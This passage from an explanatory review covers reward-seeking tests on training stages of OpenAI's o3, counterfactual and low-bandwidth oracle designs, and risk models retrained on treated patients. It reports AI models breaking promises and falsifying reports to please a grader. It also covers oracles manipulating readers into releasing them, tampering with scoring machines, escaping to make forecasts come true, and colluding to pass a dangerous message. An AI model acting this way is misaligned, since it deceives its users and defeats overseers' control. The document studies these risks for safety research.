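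The method mostly worked on models that Højmark and colleagues had deliberately trained to satisfy a particular party. For a model trained to satisfy the grader, swapping the grader's and the users' preferences changed how often it used one stylistic feature by 81 percentage points. The exception was a model trained to satisfy users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader's preferences on three of four tasks.

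They then applied the method to four stages in the training of a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no safety training. Across 14 coding tasks, the later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed little between stages when the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another, which makes it less likely that later stages were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others, including ordinary programming exercises.

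Honesty gave the most striking result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
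|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was already breaking promises at close to the higher rate before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. It largely stopped when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, but continued when only OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same widening gap.

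These results come from unreleased stages of one model, and safety training might have changed them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce reward-seeking. The results might differ because the developers trained their models for different lengths of time or on different material, or because one model absorbed the documents better than the other.

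Nobody has reported running this test on Liang and colleagues' assistants, though it would suit them. Researchers could tell one copy of an assistant that the shop collects ratings at the checkout and another copy that it collects them a month later. The customers would want honest advice in both cases. If only the first copy exaggerated, the assistant's honesty would depend on when the shop collects ratings.

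### Why such traits spread

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly. Suppose 20% of an assistant's attempts involve reasoning about the rater, and these attempts tend to score well. If a round of training makes each of them 1.2 times as likely relative to the rest, their share rises to 0.24 ÷ 1.04, or about 23%. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, expresses the change in general form:

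change in share = covariance of trait and growth ÷ average growth.

Here growth is the factor by which training multiplies an attempt's probability. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, and dividing by 1.04 gives the rise of about three points. The formula applies whatever the reason the trait and the reward go together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation that rewards only the quality of an action and includes a trait that has no effect on the reward. The trait spreads when it is more common among good actions and declines when it is more common among bad ones. If no attempt shows the trait, it cannot spread.

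Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Training in a shop, a coding test or a counselling service can all strengthen the habit of working out what the rater wants, while claiming that the cheapest television has every feature earns good ratings only in the shop. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

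If this is right, an assistant trained only in Liang and colleagues' shop had little to gain from modelling its raters, and may just have picked up a habit of describing products accurately. A general-purpose model trained on thousands of different tasks has more to gain from understanding its graders. The prediction about variety still needs a direct test on large models, but simple selection equations already predict some training results well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured how common various behaviours were before reinforcement learning and how much better they scored than the alternatives. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. The same method predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common when the developers changed the reward.

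Varied training situations may also help good traits spread. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded truthfulness, fairness and similar traits in realistic situations from health, science and education, and the improvement carried over to benchmarks outside the training. This result is consistent with a model that had adopted the rewarded goal, but a reward-seeking model would also do well if it recognised the benchmarks as graded tests.

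## An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

An assistant whose customers rate it can earn better ratings by changing what they believe or want. It could not do this if nobody read its answers, but then it would be useless. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a compromise for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. People read almost all of the answers, but the oracle earns rewards only for the few that nobody reads.

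Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a counterfactual oracle. They wanted it to work even in a very pessimistic case, so they assume that the oracle is as intelligent as possible, that at least one answer it could give would trick its readers into releasing it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle rewarded in the ordinary way would then give such an answer, whatever the question.

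### How the reward works

Each question goes through the same steps:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that an automatic system can measure later, such as a share price in three months' time.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random device hides the answer with a small probability, such as 1%. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an erasure.
4. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then does anyone read the answer.
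5. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system waits, records F and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where S is the proper score and I is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 otherwise. On average, the oracle earns the probability of hiding multiplied by its average score on hidden answers. It can't change the probability of hiding. It also can't change F on the occasions that count, because nobody reads its answer then. Proper scoring rules work only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and here the design guarantees it. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F in the world where nobody reads its answer, or the event's probability in that world if the question is whether something will happen.

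The oracle would earn no reward by tricking its readers into releasing it, because people read an answer only after the oracle has received a score of zero for it.

The operators can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely, and how likely it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke use scores that give an honest oracle a higher expected score for naming a more likely outcome. With one of these, the lopsided score that Shi and colleagues used against sabotage, an honest oracle that names an outcome with probability q expects a score of q², so it does best by naming the most likely one. If people read the scored answers, this would reward the oracle for naming an outcome that it could make likely by naming it.

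### A warning that prevents what it predicts

Suppose a warehouse owner asks how likely the roof is to leak this winter. Without a repair, the chance is 30%. A repair costs $2,000 and cuts the chance to 5%. A leak would cause $10,000 of damage.

The owner does nothing unless warned, so the oracle answers 30%. The owner reads this and repairs the roof, which lowers the chance of a leak to 5% and the expected cost from $3,000 to $2,500. The answer is then wrong as a forecast of what will happen, with an expected squared error of 0.11, compared with 0.0475 for a forecast of 5%. But it gave the owner the information they needed, which was the risk of doing nothing.

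As in the Covid-19 example, no published forecast could be right, because the owner repairs the roof if the forecast is above 25%, the point at which a repair is worthwhile. The answer of 30% isn't honest in Oesterheld and colleagues' sense, but it still leads to the right decision, and the oracle can't raise its score by steering the owner.

An oracle scored on the answers people read would have such a motive. Suppose the roof is in better condition and has only a 15% chance of leaking, so a repair would be a waste of money. If this oracle reports just over 25%, the owner will repair the roof and the oracle's expected squared error will be about 0.088. If it reports 15%, the error will be about 0.128. It therefore scores better by prompting an unnecessary repair, because a repaired roof is more predictable. The counterfactual oracle would report 15%.

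Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that turn out wrong because someone acted on them. A counterfactual oracle can give such warnings without losing reward.

### When the unread world misleads

The answer helped the first owner because that owner would have done nothing without it. Suppose a more cautious owner repairs the roof whenever the oracle's answer is hidden. The chance of a leak when the answer is hidden is then 5%, so the oracle reports 5%. If the owner mistakes this for the risk without a repair and leaves the roof alone, the chance of a leak is 30%. The owner could instead ask for the chance of a leak without a repair, but the automatic system could score that answer only if the owner sometimes skipped the repair when the answer was hidden.

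A prediction of what will happen if nobody reads it can also mislead people who want to know what will actually happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If investors and customers did read it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. So a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6.

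The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. By the formula, a perfectly trained network's published predictions would be 23% too low for every company that makes a profit. For the company that would make a profit of 6 if nobody read the prediction, the only published prediction that would come true is 10.5. The experiment shows what the network learns from this reward, but the network was too simple to test whether a capable oracle would try to manipulate its readers.

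Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, makes this a general objection. The oracle's answer assumes that nobody will read it, so anyone who reads it knows that the assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a different situation from the one the reader is in. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. The chance is 40% if nobody sees an answer, so a counterfactual oracle would answer 40%. By the formula in the example, reading this would discourage people enough to cut the chance to about 31%. Publishing 31% instead would cut it to about 23%, and further corrections would lower it towards 10%.

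Three forecasts would come true if published: 10%, 80% and 90%. An oracle that picked one would be choosing the founder's future, so Heitzig has it follow a rule instead. It must report the smallest set of probabilities that contains exactly those that could result if readers acted on any part of the set, or without an answer. If the answer must be a single range, and readers never react to a range more strongly than they would to the figures in it, the startup's range runs from 10% to 40%. The resulting chance is in that range whichever of its figures people act on.

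This removes the oracle's choice, but the answer is vague. It also omits the two optimistic forecasts, because people who start at 40% and keep correcting it never reach them. Heitzig's alternative rule includes every forecast that would come true, but its range of 10% to 90% is too wide to help the founder much. The oracle must also estimate how people would react to answers it never gives, and Heitzig doesn't settle how it could learn this. Heitzig suggests using the rule in designs like the one in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which need a fixed way to choose between forecasts that would each come true.

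The objection matters more for the founder than for the warehouse owner. The owner wants to compare acting with doing nothing. If the owner would do nothing without the oracle's answer, then what happens when nobody reads that answer is the right baseline. The founder's chances, however, depend on what she and her investors believe about them.

### The design as a causal diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows why the design removes the motive to steer. The diagrams have points for the system's decision, its reward and relevant facts about the world, with arrows from causes to effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward.

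For an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the world, because people act on what they read, and another runs from the world to the reward. The counterfactual oracle's random device always removes one of the two arrows:

| Situation | Can the answer change the world? | Does the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
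| Counterfactual oracle, answer hidden | No | Yes |

The oracle can influence events only when people read its answer, but it is scored only when the device hides the answer, so it gains nothing by influencing events.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses a twin network, a single diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer and react in the actual world, but nobody reads it in the counterfactual world. The reward depends only on how the answer compares with the counterfactual world, so no chain of arrows leads from the actual world to the reward. In the roof example, the probability of a leak is 5% in the actual world and 30% in the counterfactual world, and the oracle's reward depends only on the latter.

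These conclusions hold only if the diagram includes every way the answer can have an effect. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues warn that a diagram may only approximate reality. They mention that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, which a diagram of the game's rules would not show.

### Hiding the answer only in the system's model

Holtman's version shows users every answer. The system learns a model of the real world, then makes an altered copy of the model in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts events in the altered copy and shows that answer to its real users. In the bank-run example, the newspaper could publish every forecast, and each would describe what would happen if the newspaper published none.

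If users never see a blank screen, it is hard to learn what happens after one. Holtman suggests hiding some real answers at random, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do, or using periods when people received answers to unrelated questions. The second option works because the warehouse owner learns as little about the roof from an answer about the weather as from a blank screen.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. This approach also avoids hiding answers, since users could ask the system how likely an event would be if its answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted the answer immediately.

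The assumption that nobody will read the answer may contradict what the system knows. A conditional probability is the probability that the assumption and the event are both true, divided by the probability that the assumption is true. If the system is certain that people will read its answer, both probabilities are zero. Zero divided by zero has no definite value, so every answer fits equally well. The system could then choose its answer for other reasons, including the answer's effect on readers. Bengio and colleagues would reject questions whose assumptions are almost impossible. They would also have a second copy of the system check whether revealing the first copy's answer could do harm. Such a check might show that a forecast of 5% would lead the cautious warehouse owner to skip the repair.

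### Questions that matter only if someone reads the answer

The automatic system can score a hidden answer only if the relevant facts become known anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question about whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is hidden.

A hospital could meet this condition by using a lottery to choose treatments on the hidden occasions. Unlike with the lottery that Chen and colleagues designed, the hospital would not have to divide the score by the probability of each treatment. The forecasts can't affect a lottery with fixed odds, so an ordinary proper score would reward honesty about every treatment that could be chosen. But some patients would still get the worse treatment, and withholding forecasts from patients has its own drawbacks.

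Requests for new ideas are harder to score. If an engineer asks for a better bridge design and the device hides the answer, nobody builds the bridge and the automatic system has nothing to measure. The engineer could instead ask what design a team of experts would produce after a month's work. When the oracle's answer is hidden, the team would do the work without seeing it, and the automatic system would compare the two designs. Paul Christiano proposed a method of this kind, in which a system predicts the judgement of a human overseer.

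This saves the experts' time on most questions, but the oracle has no reason to give a better design than the experts would. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds that an imperfect imitation of people may be unsafe. For example, it might behave as if it had values that no human has.

### Ordinary training on a random sample

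As its title suggests, Wei Dai's post argues that the design is less exotic than it sounds. In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on questions with known answers. The "erasure" just means that the developer has selected a question for training. Three features matter:

- The correct answer comes from a source that the model's own answer can't influence. People may see the question, but not the model's answer.
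- The model keeps learning while people use it, so it can adapt when the world changes.
- A random device selects the training questions after the model has answered them.

Christiano explains the benefit of the last feature in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually train a model on one set of questions and then use it on others, where it may behave differently. If the model can't predict which answers the device will select, the selected answers are a fair sample of all its answers, so a model that does well on the sample should also do well on the rest.

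This guarantee holds only on average. If the device hides one answer in 100, people will read 99% of the answers that would do serious harm, and one is enough to persuade someone to release the oracle. The oracle must also be unable to predict when the device will hide an answer. If it knew that its answers were hidden only on Fridays, it could be accurate on Fridays and say anything on other days.

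The main practical problem is that scores are scarce. If the device hides one answer in 100, the developer needs about 100,000 questions to get a thousand scores. If the questions are about share prices three months ahead, each score also takes three months to arrive. Hiding one in ten would reduce the number of questions needed to about 10,000, but users would lose a tenth of their answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking several questions at once and adding up the scores. With 20 questions in each session, a thousand scores would take about 5,000 sessions, although all the answers in a session are hidden together. A developer could also start by training the model on past events, as Turtel and colleagues did, and then use the hidden answers to keep it up to date. Christiano thinks scoring a small random sample would be enough even for very capable systems.

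### Oracles that influence each other's scores

When an oracle's answer is hidden, its owner may be tempted to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because it changes the world in which the first oracle is scored.

Suppose the first warehouse owner does this, and each oracle's answer has a 1% chance of being hidden. The second oracle earns a reward only if both answers are hidden and the owner does nothing, so it reports 30%. When the first answer is hidden, the owner has a 99% chance of reading the second one and repairing the roof, so the chance of a leak is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 5.3%. The first oracle reports that figure. The owner usually reads it and leaves the roof alone, so the real risk is 30%.

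Holtman's version has the same problem if the people in its model turn to a second oracle when they see a blank screen. Separate organisations can also cause this problem unintentionally. A comment on Wei Dai's post describes several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market. When one group hides its oracle's answer, the others still publish theirs, so each oracle learns from a world that the others influence.

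For example, suppose two oracles forecast whether a company will go bankrupt. The chance is 10% unless either oracle publishes a forecast above 50%, in which case lenders withdraw and the chance rises to 80%. If both oracles forecast 10%, each is right when its own forecast is hidden. But if both forecast about 79%, each is also right when its own forecast is hidden, because the other's is nearly always public then. Self-fulfilling prophecies are therefore possible again, although neither oracle could create one alone.

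The firms could prevent this by using the same random device, so that both answers are always hidden together. Only forecasts of 10% would then score well. Sharing a device is easy for a developer that runs many copies of one oracle, but rival firms would have to agree to it.

### Interests outside the present question

Giving the oracle zero reward for answers that people read removes its motive to steer events for the sake of its score. This leaves other motives in place and makes them harder to outweigh.

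The forecaster in Boutilier's example, whose kickback was worth 0.02, lied only if her belief was close to the mayor's threshold of 50%. If the mayor hid one forecast in 100 and scored only those, the average penalty for a lie would be a hundred times smaller. Even if she were certain it would stay dry, she would expect to lose only 0.005 by reporting 50%, and would gain almost 0.02. Multiplying the score by 100 would only restore the original penalty.

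An oracle whose objective includes its scores on later questions has an outside interest of the same kind. It would get no reward for a published answer, but that answer could raise its later scores by making the world more predictable. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the objective to cover only the present episode, the period from a question to its reward.

Commenters on Wei Dai's post discussed whether training would produce such an oracle. One of them, Ofer, imagined a training method that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds and replaces its parameters with random ones when it fails. A model that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 episodes, while one that succeeds 90% of the time has almost no chance. A model that uses its answers to make later questions easier is therefore more likely to survive.

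Most current methods instead adjust a model to improve its score on the present question, which discourages it from accepting a lower score now to get higher scores later. Christiano replied that most training methods in use are known to settle, at least roughly, on good performance within each episode. Ofer accepted that the argument doesn't apply to this kind of training, but thought it might still apply to methods that imitate evolution.

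Evan Hubinger was less reassured, because some developers train many models side by side and keep the most successful, which directly rewards success across episodes. Even without this, he argued, training might more easily find a model that cares about the future in general, since such a model may be simpler than one that stops caring at a boundary its developers chose. Wei Dai doubted this for a model that gives a single answer per episode, because training would keep reducing its concern for later episodes.

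### A model that learned a different goal

The design specifies the oracle's reward, but a trained model may not aim for exactly that reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that a model often receives no rewards after training. They predict its behaviour by assuming that it acts as if it were still trying to get the rewards it received in training.

In a comment on the post, Alex Turner questions whether the automatic system is out of the oracle's reach. The system is a physical machine, and a sufficiently capable oracle might find a way to tamper with it. Making the machine hard to tamper with only repeats the original problem of confining a system that is trying to escape.

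Wei Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if the machine just stores the answer and measures its distance from a figure from elsewhere. Christiano added that ordinary training doesn't favour models that tamper with the machine. He thought the danger was that the model might learn a goal its developers didn't intend.

Wei Dai then explained how hard that problem is. One model might try to make its answer match the facts, while another might try to get a good result from the scoring machine. We can't tell the two apart from their scores alone, as with the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues tested for.

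Even the first model might not be safe. If it could escape from its computer, it could change the facts to match its answer, for example by forecasting that the roof will leak and then causing the leak. The developers need a model that predicts as well as it can while acting as if it couldn't influence the outcome, even when it can. Wei Dai considers this a rather unnatural kind of agent and doubts that training would easily produce one.

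An oracle that only predicts what the scoring machine will reward could also cause harm without tampering. Suppose it predicts that a hostile government will seize the machine before its answer is scored and reward answers that help that government. The oracle can't tell whether people will read its answer, so it would give them an answer that helps the government too. Wei Dai points out that such problems aren't specific to counterfactual oracles, but he thinks they make it misleading to call the design safe.

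### Limiting what the oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read and score every answer. For safety, it limits the oracle to a short list of answers, none of which could lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the oracle can answer only yes or no.

Scores are no longer scarce, and the operators can ask questions that depend on someone acting on the answer. For example, to decide which research project to fund, they can fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They can judge the results entirely subjectively. A counterfactual oracle couldn't earn a reward this way, because nobody would fund a hidden choice.

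However, even a short answer can steer events. The hospital's advisor needed only to name the worse treatment, and the mayor's forecaster needed only to say "rain". Suppose the oracle picks one of ten shares and earns 1 if that share comes first over the next week, about 0.89 if it comes second, and so on down to zero for last place. If investors rush to buy whichever share the oracle names, the oracle can make its own choice come first. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

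The list is also safe only for one answer at a time. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. But the two oracles could each send half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit if it led to their release. The operators can prevent this by scoring the first half and shutting down the first oracle before they ask the second, but only if they can check the first half by itself.

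## Patients for whom a risk score is withheld

When doctors act on a model's risk scores, they change the patient records used to train the next model. Some statisticians therefore propose that hospitals withhold the scores for a random group of patients and train the next model on that group alone. This is a practical counterpart to an oracle that earns rewards only for answers nobody reads, although the risk models are formulas that researchers fit to patient records and have no motive to steer anyone.

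### A model that learns from treated patients

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with a warning sign for heart attacks and 1,000 without it. If nobody gets preventive treatment, 40% of the first group and 15% of the second will have a heart attack. Treatment cuts the risk for patients with the sign to 10%. Doctors treat anyone whose score is above 20%, and the clinic trains each new model on the latest results:

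| Model | Score with the sign | Score without it | Patients treated | Heart attacks among patients with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 15% | Those with the sign | 100 |
| Second | 10% | 15% | Nobody | 400 |
| Third | 40% | 15% | Those with the sign | 100 |

The second model learns from patients whom doctors treated because of the first, so it rates people with the warning sign as being at lower risk than people without it. Doctors who trust the second model stop the treatment, and 300 more people have heart attacks. For patients with the sign, each model is right about the period before doctors start using it and wrong about the period when they do.

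*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) compares this to flu vaccination. A successful campaign makes flu look like a minor risk, so a model trained on the results might make vaccination seem unnecessary. The paper analyses what happens when a hospital keeps retraining its model on the results of treatment and doctors always treat more intensively when the score is higher. Exactly one score then equals the risk that remains after doctors have acted on it. Successive models settle on that score if doctors respond gently enough to changes in it, but end up alternating between two values if doctors respond too strongly, as in the clinic.

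Suppose doctors adjust the treatment so that the risk for patients with the sign is 40% minus three-quarters of the score. Successive models give 40%, 10%, 32.5% and about 16%, and settle near 23%. That score is performatively stable, like the honest forecasts of a bank run, but it isn't much use to a doctor because it is neither the risk without treatment nor the risk with full treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a stable score leads doctors to treat patients less than their untreated risk would justify.

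Retraining can also make a better model look worse. In a simulation, Liley and colleagues replaced a crude model, whose forecasts were wrong by about 12 percentage points on average, with a type of model that suited the data better. The new model was wrong by about 6 points when nobody acted on the scores, but by about 20 when it learned from patients whom doctors had treated based on the crude model's scores. A hospital that compared the crude model's 12-point error with the new model's 20-point error would keep the crude model.

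### Training only on patients without a score

Liley and colleagues suggested a hold-out set as one way to avoid the problem. The hospital picks some patients at random and computes no score for them. Their doctors use ordinary judgement and can offer any treatment. The hospital trains the next model only on data from these patients, so the model estimates the risk under ordinary care without a score. Doctors need that estimate when they decide whether to do more.

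The hospital can't get the same result by training on patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated, including the score itself, so the patients are not a representative sample. The hospital could instead record every treatment and model its effects, but records seldom show how far a score influenced a decision. It could also prescribe a fixed treatment for each score, but that would take away the doctors' discretion and, in the United Kingdom, bring the model under the rules for medical devices.

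A hold-out set can also fail if doctors learn how the score works and apply the same reasoning to patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that some doctors could treat only held-out patients, where this is ethical.

### How many patients to hold out

If the hospital holds out too few patients, the next model will be poor. If it holds out too many, few people will benefit from a good one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

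cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. The cost could be the number of people who fall ill.

Suppose 10% of patients fall ill without a score, and the rate with a score is 6% plus 4/n. With 10,000 patients, the results are:

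| Patients held out | Illness rate with a score | Ill, held out | Ill, others | Total ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0% | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 6.8% | 50 | 646 | 696 |
| 1,000 | 6.4% | 100 | 576 | 676 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 200 | 496 | 696 |
| 5,000 | 6.1% | 500 | 304 | 804 |

The best size for the held-out group is 1,000 patients, or 10% of the population. Holding out too many is safer than holding out too few, because a group of 100 would cancel the whole benefit of the score, while a group of 1,900 would add only about 17 illnesses. With this kind of learning curve, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a hospital system with a million patients would hold out 10,000 of them, or 1%.

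Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare how much harm each strategy causes, beyond what would occur with a perfect score, as the population grows. They assume that risks drift over time and that harm is proportional to the score's squared error. If the population becomes a thousand times larger, a hospital that uses hold-out sets and updates the model more often can limit the growth in this excess harm to about a hundredfold. If the hospital never updates the model, or retrains it on everyone, the excess harm grows at least a thousandfold.

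In practice, the hospital doesn't know k₂(n) and has to estimate it by training models on samples of different sizes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues offer two algorithms for this. One assumes the learning curve has a simple shape, and the other allows irregular curves but gives less precise answers when the curve does have that simple shape. Both choose the next sample size to try based on how much it should improve the estimate.

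The example applies the algorithms to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks itself, so in the example doctors give it only to the 10% of women with the highest scores. The population has 80,000 pregnancies a year, and the hospital system updates the score every five years, so N is 400,000. The first algorithm gives a recommended hold-out size of 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), and the second gives 13,313. The expected numbers of cases over five years are almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164 respectively.

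If nobody had a score, there would be about 8,800 or 9,400 cases, depending on which of the paper's two estimates of k₁ is right. These figures imply that going without a score causes roughly 17 to 32 extra cases among the 10,271 women, while the whole population has between 630 and 1,230 fewer cases than if nobody had a score. These estimates are only illustrative, partly because the learning curve comes from synthetic data. In the paper's text, the risk with aspirin is 63% of the risk without it, but the formula uses 37%. If the text is right, the score prevents fewer cases than estimated here.

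### Is it ethical to withhold a score?

The women without a score bear a risk for the benefit of others, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that this "appears ethically tenuous". They reply that the alternatives are worse, because without a hold-out set the score becomes inaccurate for everyone. They assume in their calculation that some finite benefit to other patients can justify leaving one patient without a score. They concede that where this is unacceptable, the hospital has to use a worse model.

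*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) explains why asking for volunteers may not answer the objection. People who volunteer differ from those who don't, so the next model would be less accurate for the groups that didn't volunteer. The hospital could instead withhold scores from whole clinics or districts chosen at random. All patients at the same clinic would then get the same standard of care, but care would depend on where people live.

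A hospital would have no reason to use a risk score that it didn't expect to help, so it can't justify withholding the score with the usual defence of randomised trials, that nobody knows which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues answer that a hold-out set has a different purpose from a trial. It preserves a benefit that would otherwise decay, whereas a trial is meant to produce new knowledge while existing care stays the same.

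Chislett and colleagues think the ethics of withholding risk scores for a hold-out set of patients depend on the model. SPARRA, a Scottish model, estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors consider many other things besides the score, so any harm from withholding it is likely to be small and slow, and a hold-out set may be defensible even without consent. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate of hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. A missed warning could be fatal, and the patients are too ill to give proper consent. They call a hold-out set in that case a gross violation of research ethics.

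An inaccurate sepsis score is also more dangerous than an inaccurate SPARRA score, so hold-out sets are hardest to justify where an accurate update matters most. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) adds that the objection to hold-out sets gets stronger as doctors rely more on a tool, because withholding it then means giving less than standard care. The paper proposes using causal inference to estimate the model's performance while accounting for the treatments it prompts.

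### When a harmful model looks accurate

In the clinic, doctors treated the patients with the worst prospects, and the first model looked wrong because the treatment worked. A model can instead look right when doctors reserve a treatment for patients with good prospects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, so it treats only those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to it.

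Suppose the centre has equal numbers of patients with slow- and fast-growing tumours. The model learned its forecasts of six-month survival, 60% and 40%, when everyone got radiotherapy:

| Patients treated | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Only slow-growing | 60% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.22 |

AUC, the ranking measure used in the tests on news events, is here the chance that a survivor had a higher forecast than a patient who died, with ties counted as half. The new policy causes the deaths of 20 of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, and the AUC improves because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

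The average squared error also improves, even though the forecast for patients with fast-growing tumours is now 20 points too high. These patients' deaths have become more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the wrong forecast raises it. An advisor rewarded for accuracy would have had an incentive to cause this result. The cancer model had no such incentive, but a hospital that judged it by either measure would think it was working well.

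Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when a model can harm patients without its AUC falling, in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Doctors used to treat everyone or nobody, and now treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall after doctors start using the model. When the outcome is survival, every treatment that never does harm meets this condition. Using the model still harms patients if it leads doctors to withhold such a treatment from a group that the treatment was helping. Both results hold however accurate the model was on past data.

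Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so the AUC rises if that group's results move away from the other group's and falls if they move closer. Whether that is good news depends on the old and new policies:

| Doctors now treat | Doctors used to treat | A rise in AUC means | A fall in AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
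| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre is in the first row and the heart clinic is in the last. The clinic's first model prevented 300 heart attacks, and its AUC fell from about 0.66 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. In simulations that did not assume unusually strong treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

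### Calibrated before and after

Checking calibration would have caught the cancer centre's mistake, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than ranking. They also show that good calibration doesn't mean a model has improved patients' outcomes. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for every group of patients, either the treatment didn't change or the change didn't affect the outcome.

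If the forecasts are calibrated both beforehand and afterwards, each group's forecast equals both its old and its new survival rate, so the two rates must be equal. With only two groups, each has its own forecast. In a model with many features, patients with the same forecast may differ, and benefits to some could cancel out harm to others while the model stays calibrated.

The theorem shows only that using such a model did not change the outcome it predicts, so Van Amsterdam and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that the model is useless for treatment decisions. If the cancer centre had stopped treating slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the forecasts would have remained calibrated, but the patients would have been spared the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

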